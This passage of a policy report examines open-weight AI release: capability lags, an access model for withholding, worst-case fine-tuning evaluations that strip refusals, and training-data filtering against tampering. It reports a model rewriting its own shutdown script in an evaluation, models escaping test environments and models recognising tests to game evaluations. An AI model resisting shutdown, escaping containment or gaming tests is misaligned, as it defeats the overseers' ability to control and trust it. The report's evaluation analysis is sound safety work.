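None of these estimates covers biology, where a delay could matter most. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities, so nobody yet knows how long defenders would have between the first closed model that could help an amateur make a virus and the first open-weight model that could do the same.

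### How the counting rule changes the answer

Estimates of the general lag range from two months to ten, partly because researchers measure it differently. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so its estimate of the general lag has grown slightly while AISI's estimate of the cyber lag has shrunk. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier put the general lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data.

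Epoch AI gives two reasons its own figure may be too low. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models* supports the second reason. It compares results on 17 tests and finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones.

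Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the day a closed model first reached the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, and the lag counted to that day was 93 days.

The public could download an equivalent model 64 days after a closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Defenders therefore had at least 64 days to prepare for anything the new model can do. They had longer for abilities reflected in lower scores, because closed models had passed those scores earlier.

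| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Harder simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
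| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If open-weight models followed the same path four to seven months later, the best closed models would complete tasks about 2.2 to 3.8 times as long (2^(4/3.6) to 2^(7/3.6)). When the best closed model could complete a 24-hour task, the best open-weight model would be able to complete one of about 6 to 11 hours.

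This is only an illustration, because the lag comes from cyber tests and the doubling time mostly from software tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates both from METR's data. It finds a lag of 4.4 months and a longer doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which give a smaller ratio of 1.74. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, also finds that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones. If that continued, the lag would shrink.

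### What one developer's restraint is worth

These lags measure how long a capability stays with closed developers while others keep publishing open-weight models. An open-weight developer that withholds a model may delay the spread of its capabilities by much less. GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. Kimi K3 overtook it in July, GLM-5.3 took the lead after its release in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a new high in November. If Z.AI or Moonshot had withheld one of these models, the other would probably have published something as strong within about three months.

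Greenblatt estimates that even a three-month delay to the first open model that helps people make weapons would save about 25,000 lives in expectation. That gives a developer a strong reason to wait even when it expects a rival to publish. A rule that bound both companies would delay such a model longer. The next strongest open-weight models might then come from the United States, where Amazon's Ergo leads. Raschka puts Ergo about three months behind the Chinese leader in overall ability.

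### Prices and hardware

AISI also found that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models did not all get equally far in these runs, so it compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

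AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies, so the real costs may have differed. DeepSeek has since raised its charge for generated text, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August according to Mozilla, but even at 4.6 times the old price a run would cost only about $5.50. Commey points out that these prices leave out the attacker's labour and the work of getting into a target. Real attacks can also need more computing than a test run. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the computing cost of one attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3 at about $1,000.

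A model can be cheap to use as a service but very expensive to run privately. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, opened a hosted service at once and published the weights 11 days later. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Storing the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors, which would cost $1.6 million at $25,000 each, the price Solaiman and colleagues used for an earlier model.

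People who can't afford this can rent processors or pay a company that hosts the model. Compared with running their own copy, using a hosted one makes attackers easier to monitor and gives defenders less privacy.

Other models need much less hardware. OpenAI designed the larger of its two gpt-oss models to run on one 80-gigabyte processor and the smaller to run in 16 gigabytes of memory. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes Z.AI's latest model as small for a model that matches the results of the leading public American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. For an amateur with a home computer, the delay may therefore be closer to a year than to five months.

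The need for skill and maintenance also slows people down. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24 per cent maintenance and 23 per cent the difficulty of deployment. Only 17 per cent thought the models were not good enough. A well-funded attacker can overcome these obstacles more easily than a small hospital can, so the attacker may be able to use a model that needs a lot of hardware first, even if both can download it on the same day.

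### Commey's model of who waits

Commey turns this problem into a mathematical model. It compares four policies:

- Under **controlled access**, the developer keeps the weights and hosts the model or restricts who can use it.
- Under **defender-first access**, selected defenders get the model at once and everyone else gets the weights after a set time.
- With **safeguarded open weights**, the developer publishes immediately but leaves default protections in the model.
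- With **minimally restricted open weights**, it publishes immediately with few protections.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get a withheld model. Opportunistic attackers have few ways of finding a substitute and mostly act when access is cheap and easy. Defenders are spread across many organisations, and some of them also find substitutes.

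Commey treats the time each group needs to find a substitute as random and assumes that a group without one has the same chance of getting it each day, however long it has already waited. This gives an exponential distribution. If λ is the rate per year, the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ years. When there are several routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, if theft alone would take two years on average and a rival's release alone would also take two, each has a rate of 0.5 per year. Their combined rate is 1 per year, so the average wait falls to one year.

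In the baseline, Commey assumes for illustration that sophisticated adversaries obtain substitutes at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70. At these rates, adversaries wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17. After a year, 61 per cent of the adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of defenders.

### When restriction favours adversaries

To compare the groups over time, Commey adds up how long each one has access and gives less weight to later years. With a discount rate ρ, the result for a group is:

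discounted access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's discounted access under restriction increases with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes, so sophisticated adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a maximum of 2.86.

Release would then help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, because a larger share of defenders would otherwise still lack access. After one year, the share of each group that has access only because of the release is e^(−λ), or 39 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders. But release helps opportunistic attackers most, because the share is nearly 100 per cent if they have almost no other way to get access. The case for withholding therefore rests mainly on delaying them.

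Release can also help adversaries more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ = 0.2), so release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders within a year. In another, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still helps adversaries slightly more because the model is five times as useful to them.

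It isn't clear which case is realistic. Theft and illicit purchases favour adversaries, while programmes that give vetted defenders access to closed models favour defenders. A rival's open release reaches both on the same day. Commey's model treats the two waiting times as independent, which Commey acknowledges rules out such shared events. If rivals' open releases are the main source of substitutes, as the measured lags suggest, the difference in access may be small, and the time each side needs to put a model to use will matter more.

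### The chance of a head start

A defender-first period works only if the selected defenders have protection running before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find substitutes and τ the length of the period in years. Then:

chance of a head start = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

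The fraction is the chance that defenders win the race if it has no time limit. The rest is the chance that one side or the other finishes before the period ends. For a half-year period with Commey's baseline rates, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95:

2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.5)) = 0.72 × 0.82 = 0.60

A λ of 0.95 may be too low for cyber skills. If adversaries found a substitute after five months on average, in the middle of AISI's range, λ would be 12/5 = 2.4 and the chance would fall to 0.47. If defenders also needed two years on average instead of about five months, μ would be 0.5 and the chance would fall to 0.13.

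| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Half-year period | One-year period | No time limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 5 months (λ = 2.4) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 24 months (μ = 0.5) | 5 months (λ = 2.4) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Doubling the withholding period from six months to a year helps defenders little when adversaries are quick. Deploying fixes faster helps much more, so a developer that wants to help defenders should probably focus on testing and distributing fixes before it considers a longer delay.

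The assumption that adversaries have a constant daily chance of getting a substitute also affects these results. At λ = 2.4, 18 per cent of them have one within a month, which is plausible for theft but less so if they are waiting for a rival to train a model. If every adversary instead got a substitute exactly five months after the model appeared, the chance of a head start would be 1 − e^(−2.5 × 5/12), or 0.65, with fast defenders and 0.19 with slow ones, so deployment speed is still the larger influence.

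All these figures describe one representative deployment. A programme that reached only a tenth of hospitals could succeed quickly in each of those and still leave the rest exposed.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey then adds to the calculation the ordinary benefits of access, the harm from each kind of attacker, and a one-off loss for publishing weights, which can't be taken back. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first period of 1.72 years ranks narrowly ahead of immediate safeguarded release, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted release. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit.

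Commey varied 13 of the inputs together in 2,048 combinations to see how much depends on them. The best policy was safeguarded open weights in 43.6 per cent of combinations, defender-first access in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. Commey then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges for every input.

| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
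|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safeguarded open weights | 91.8% together with defender-first access | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first access | See above | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares count every combination equally, however unlikely it is, and Commey chose the ranges without data on how often each value occurs, so the shares are not probabilities that a policy is right. For example, the main ranges let adversaries find substitutes at 0.3 to 3 times the defenders' rate. About three-quarters of that range lies above 1, so adversaries are faster by assumption in most combinations. Some of the 642 wins for defender-first access were also close to ties, with 118 having a margin of less than 0.01, compared with a median margin of 0.227.

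The shares are more useful for finding out which inputs matter. As opportunistic misuse rises from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share for controlled access rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent. As adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, that share falls from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. The answer therefore depends more on how many amateurs a release would enable, and how much harm they would do, than on the speed of sophisticated attackers, which gets most of the attention in arguments about delay. The share for controlled access also falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of open access go from low to high. The share for safeguarded release rises from 26.8 to 60.4 per cent as additional defenders become more productive.

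Safeguards do well partly because Commey assumes in the baseline that they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. That may be too optimistic, because amateurs can already download many uncensored variants.

The model is also poorly suited to assessing the most dangerous releases. In the baseline, safeguarded release yields 0.26 a year more in ordinary benefits than controlled access does, or about 0.74 in total after discounting. Across the main ranges, the one-off loss from publishing such weights is 0.15 to 0.65, which is always less than that total. An AI model that could help someone start a pandemic might cause a far larger loss. Commey recognises that if amateur misuse or irreversible harm is severe enough, controlled access may be better than release no matter how quickly adversaries find substitutes.

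### What nobody has measured

AISI's results can't be used directly as rates in Commey's model, because they compare release dates, while the rates depend on how long it takes a particular group to gain use of an equivalent AI model. A state agency that stole a closed model's weights would not have to wait for an open one, and public tests would not show that it already had access.

Commey lists four unmeasured quantities besides the time defenders need to turn access into protection and the rate at which hosted models block defenders. The first two are how long sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each take to get an adequate substitute. The third is how many attackers act only because a model is public, and how much harm they do. The fourth is how much useful defensive work wider access produces, compared with the attacks it makes possible.

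Some of these quantities are much easier to measure than others. Providers already know which requests they refuse and could publish how long exemptions take to grant. Developers that run defender-first programmes could record when each recipient gets access and when its protection starts working. Intelligence agencies may know something about theft, but they are unlikely to publish it. The number of amateurs who would misuse an open-weight model is the hardest to estimate and, in Commey's results, one of the most important.

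Commey proposes that anyone reviewing a release name the groups it affects, estimate each group's access with and without the release, and state in advance what would reopen the decision. New foreign weights, a large fall in running costs or a failure to deploy promised defences would each be a reason to reopen it. Commey also wants a public record of when each model was announced, when hosted access began, when its weights were published, and when each group could actually use them. Kimi K3 was announced on 16 July 2026, hosted access began the same day, and its weights were published on 27 July. Nobody has published the date of usable access to the weights for attackers or defenders.

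## Whether tests before release can show what a modified model could do

Withholding a model is worthwhile only if the model is dangerous, so the developer has to find out whether it is before publishing the weights. Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In the same month, Anthropic said that, despite extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Opus 4.6 is a closed model, so Anthropic at least knew which version people would use. The developer of an open-weight model also has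 to judge modified versions that others may make after release.

### Why the released version gives only a lower bound

In an ordinary test, evaluators give the finished model questions or tasks and score what it produces. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability, because the model might do better with different wording, more time or better tools. Open weights widen the gap between the score and what the model could do, since other people can change the model itself.

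Refusals make the problem worse, because a refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it gave the model written questions about the stages of a biological attack. The model refused to answer and scored zero. After further training, it scored above the human expert level of about 20 per cent.

In a worst-case test, evaluators first modify the model as a capable attacker would and then measure what it can do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model, so evaluators should assume that an attacker will get past the refusals. The result is a better lower bound on what people could get out of the weights, because a team with more money or later tools might still get more. Tse and colleagues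 describe it, less accurately, as a tighter upper bound.

### The gpt-oss study

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-120b by considering an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

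They trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. During this training, the biology version had a web browser, and the hacking version had a browser and a command line.

OpenAI tested whether either version would reach the High level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI mainly compared the two versions with o3, a closed model of its own that it had judged to be below High.

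| Test | Level of human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biological knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3 and about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, about level with other open-weight models |
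| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Below the experts and o3, above other open-weight models |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | Below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks | Not measured | 0% without hints, the same as o3 |

On four further biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

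Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in hacking. Most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but in hacking the original model had never refused the tasks and rarely found anything useful online. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. An attacker could make that many attempts to find flaws in a private copy of some software, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

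OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the modified model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the modified model. OpenAI therefore released the weights, but accepted that doing so might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available.

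### How far the conclusion can be trusted

OpenAI invited outsiders to criticise its method before release. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. For example, OpenAI reran the test on laboratory protocols after finding that an earlier version had overestimated the models.

METR's review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's report. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions did not change.

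METR could not get OpenAI to say exactly what score would count as High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. This matters because much of the reassurance comes from the comparison with o3, which had already beaten the expert level on three of four biology tests and, by April 2025, had matched a top team of virologists on another. The trial with 153 novices, described earlier, supports OpenAI's decision, since AI models from mid-2025 did not measurably help beginners in the laboratory. But outsiders cannot check how far below High either model was.

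Wallace and colleagues also say they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Because they did not fine-tune the rival models, gpt-oss-120b looks more dangerous relative to them than it was, and the study did not show how dangerous the rivals could become if they were fine-tuned too.

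### Which later releases repeated the test

Thinking Machines ran a similar but apparently less demanding test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models from 2026. According to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. These versions did about as well as existing open-weight models. Unlike OpenAI, the company does not report training them to get better at those tasks, so its result is weaker evidence of what a professional team could achieve.

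Four outside organisations also tested the models. FAR.AI looked for dangerous skills in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of the four found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models. The company gives its conclusions without scores, and Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company published Inkling's weights in July but held back Inkling-Small's until it had finished testing that model.

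Z.AI's account of GLM-5.3 mentions evaluations by security partners but not whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous. DeepSeek's policy calls for testing without external filters, but these tests don't change the model's weights. Casper says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that research has shown that tampering is very effective, but that few developers test for it.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most evaluation practices were made for closed models and miss the additional risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation", meaning tests that account for those risks. They checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four of their recommendations. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

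### How much testing a release needs

Worst-case tests are expensive, so requiring one for every small open-weight model would be excessive. Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed them would get the most intensive tests, models level with them would go through standard protocols, and models well below them would need only simplified evaluation. This saves money, but the best closed models keep improving. A model well below them in 2028 may be more dangerous than any model available today, so a model should qualify for simplified evaluation only if it also falls below a fixed level of danger.

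Under European law's principle of proportionality, regulators weigh the burden of a test against the information it provides. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that they need to know which evaluations are equally effective to choose the least burdensome. Testing the released version is less burdensome than a worst-case test, but for open weights it does not provide the same information. The principle would therefore not justify skipping the worst-case test for a model near a dangerous threshold.

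### Naming the attacker

The phrase "worst case" is vague unless evaluators specify which actor they have in mind. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor, and the last column below lists suggested requirements for a test of each.

| Actor | What they can do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Run the model with published jailbreaks and ready-made tools | The released version, and one that no longer refuses |
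| Skilled developer | Fine-tune or edit the model on one machine with public tools | Modest changes made with the same tools |
| Professional team | Fine-tune the whole model and build software around it | Extensive fine-tuning and custom tools |
| Well-resourced actor | Match a developer's expertise, data and computing power | The developer's best methods and specialist data |

The harder test is also needed to assess what ordinary users could do, since they can download uncensored variants. Casper counted about 7,000 of these on Hugging Face in late 2025.

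OpenAI's imagined attacker falls between the last two types. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 processor time, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The attacker's budget was also seven figures, so it could have matched the cost of the final training run. The attacker more likely lacked the expertise and the money for earlier experiments.

Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or state them inconsistently, and proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Suppose a trained virologist has $5,000 and no programming skills, while a criminal group has ten programmers, $5 million and no biologist. A single score for biological risk would not show that the virologist may need a model that can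 plan and use software without help, while the group may need one that can correct mistakes in the laboratory.

Zhang wants developers to write down these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. Otherwise a developer could see a worrying result and then decide the attacker it had simulated was unrealistic. Shared descriptions would also make results easier to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) found that studies of tampering differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success.

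METR notes that OpenAI's study left out the case of a biology start-up that, intending no harm, extensively retrains the model for its own research and then publishes the new weights. Someone else could misuse that version without the start-up's skills or money.

### Hosted results do not carry over

Released weights can also behave differently from the hosted service even when nobody has modified them. In Concordia AI's November 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813, described earlier, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of trials without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

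A company that downloaded the model and ran it without those filters could expect roughly the higher figure, 40 per cent, in the same situation. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attempt in five runs would be 92 per cent without the filters (1 − 0.6^5) and 47 per cent with them (1 − 0.88^5). This difference shows that a regulator should not accept results from a hosted service as evidence about the weights. The figures do not predict how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary work, because the evaluation covers one behaviour in an artificial setting.

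### How small steps add up

Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling by its low marginal risk, pointing out that defenders already have to deal with models at least as capable. Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one, as the earlier example of ten releases showed, and imprecise tests make the rise harder to notice.

Suppose a model scoring 60 on some test would give amateurs dangerous help, and the best public model scores 40. Every two months, a new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last. The test has a margin of error of 4 points, so each developer can honestly report no clear advance over existing models.

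| Release | Months since the start | Score | Gain over the previous best | Total gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 12 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 14 | 61 | 3 | 21 |

The seventh release crosses the dangerous level, although it adds no more than the first. If every 10 points doubled an amateur's chance of success, each release would raise that chance by 23 per cent, and all seven together would multiply it by 4.3.

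These numbers are invented, but the margin of error is realistic, since some of OpenAI's results were uncertain by several points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this kind of gradual rise and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Developers could compare each new model with the best one available on a fixed date. If a total gain of 10 points triggered a full review, the fourth release in the example would get one.

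### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, or get a high score by finding the answers instead of solving the problem. To guard against models looking up answers, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles, and it saw no cheating through the browser.

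Models are probably less able to hide their skills in worst-case tests, because the extra training in these tests rewards success at the dangerous task. The tests are less useful for assessing a model's tendencies, such as whether it resists shutdown, since a model could learn to behave well only when it detects a test. Evaluators who have the weights can also examine what happens inside the model, but nobody has shown that this reliably exposes such behaviour.

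### Better tools after release

A test result can go out of date even if the weights never change, because the software around a model can improve after release. This software determines how long the model can work, which tools it can use and how it recovers from mistakes.

The original CTI-REALM cybersecurity test limited the number of messages a model could exchange, and a model that ran out scored zero even on the stages it had completed. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports results for 26 models without that limit. The two best open-weight models matched or beat the two strongest closed ones, and one did so at less than a tenth of the running cost. An evaluator who kept the limit would have underestimated what an attacker could get from the same weights by letting the model run longer.

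Tools also helped models with a harmless task, drawing conclusions from medical research. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), all the open-weight models scored higher with tools, and GLM-5.2 gained most, by 0.171 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Scores fell under stricter conditions, so part of the gain may have come from models looking up the answers.

In 2025, giving gpt-oss-120b more attempts or taking a vote among its answers helped little, but developers can't assume the same will be true of later models. They could at least report how scores change as the model gets more time and better tools. A score that is still rising when the test ends suggests that the test stopped too early.

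### Who should do the testing

Developers have the best methods for modifying their own models, but they also want to release them. An outside laboratory is more independent but may bring out fewer of the model's capabilities, which would make the model look safer than it is. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to do the fine-tuning while an outside body chooses what kind of attacker to simulate, sets the threshold in advance and scores the results. For the most capable models, that body should also have full access to the weights to check whether the developer tried hard enough.

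The tests create their own hazards. A successful worst-case test produces a more dangerous version of the model, which evaluators have to keep secure. OpenAI did not release its modified versions and described its methods only in general terms. Models can also escape a test environment, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, cites a report that Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems.

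A government institute could do this work, but the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models as of August 2026. MacCarthy considers this a mistake. Some people defend the exclusion by saying that reviews are pointless when anyone can remove the safeguards. He replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models. A better answer is that the review should include a worst-case test, which tests the model after its safeguards are removed.

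### When to test again

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tools, agent abilities or type of release. Publicly releasing the weights of a hosted model would therefore require new tests even if the model stayed the same.

Changes outside the developer's control can matter just as much. Three of them would be good reasons to test again:

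- New software substantially improves the scores of similar models on dangerous tasks.
- Somebody publishes a modified version that is much more capable than the one the developer tested.
- Running costs fall so far that a less wealthy kind of attacker can use the model.

Developers can look for early signs of these changes by studying misuse of similar hosted models and by testing variants that people share publicly. While the weights are still private, developers can stop the release if a test goes badly, so they should run the last test shortly before publication, with the best tools available then. After publication, defenders can still use new tests to learn what to repair, and the next developer can use the results to make a more accurate comparison.

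## Whether safeguards can be built into the weights

A developer whose model fails a worst-case test may still be able to release a safer version. The protection has to be in the weights, because anyone running a copy can leave out filters and monitoring. Its value then depends on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives deliberate modification. The best-tested approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This lasts much longer under such modification than refusal training does, but in the models tested so far, a skilled person with the right training text can still reverse it with few resources.

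### Hiding a skill and never teaching it

Refusal training hides a model's knowledge without removing it. Unlearning, in which developers adjust a finished model until it does badly on a chosen topic, has much the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that hiding knowledge can plausibly work only when people use the model through a service its developer monitors.

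If the developer removes material on a subject from the training data, the model never learns that subject. An attacker then has to teach it to the model, rather than just overcome the model's refusal to discuss it. Teaching requires suitable text, computing power and some skill in training models.

### The "Deep Ignorance" experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) tested this idea on biology. The researchers used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological weapons, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. About 92 per cent of documents passed this search and needed no further checks. A small classifier could then examine the rest, to separate a text on making a pathogen from one advising people to cover their mouths when they cough.

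The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text. Their strong filter discarded every document the term list had flagged, without using the classifier. This removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final phase. Their weak filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5 per cent of documents there.

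Filtering was cheap. The whole process took 80 Nvidia H100 processors a day and a half, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour. The classifier used about 0.8 per cent as much computing as the training itself.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about weapons-related biology when they had to complete an answer without seeing any options. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, but still worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. All the questions tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the models were much less capable than frontier models.

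O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology text to see how quickly the missing knowledge came back. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge. It did quickly undo circuit breaking, an alternative method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up.

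The 300 million tokens amount to only about 0.05 per cent of the text used to train these models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of reversing the filter at under $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the harder part. The harmless documents and questions used in the experiment came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous collection would probably take more expertise to assemble.

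### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use information that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a passage containing the answer. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker could both fine-tune the model and supply the text. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore help with whatever its user can find, so filtering offers more protection when dangerous information is hard to find.

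Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* describes an attempt to build safe conduct into a model from the start, partly by removing or rewriting unsafe web text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes almost anywhere.

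Filters also discard useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the "Deep Ignorance" classifier catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. It would flag about 125 harmless documents for every 100 hazardous ones in the data.

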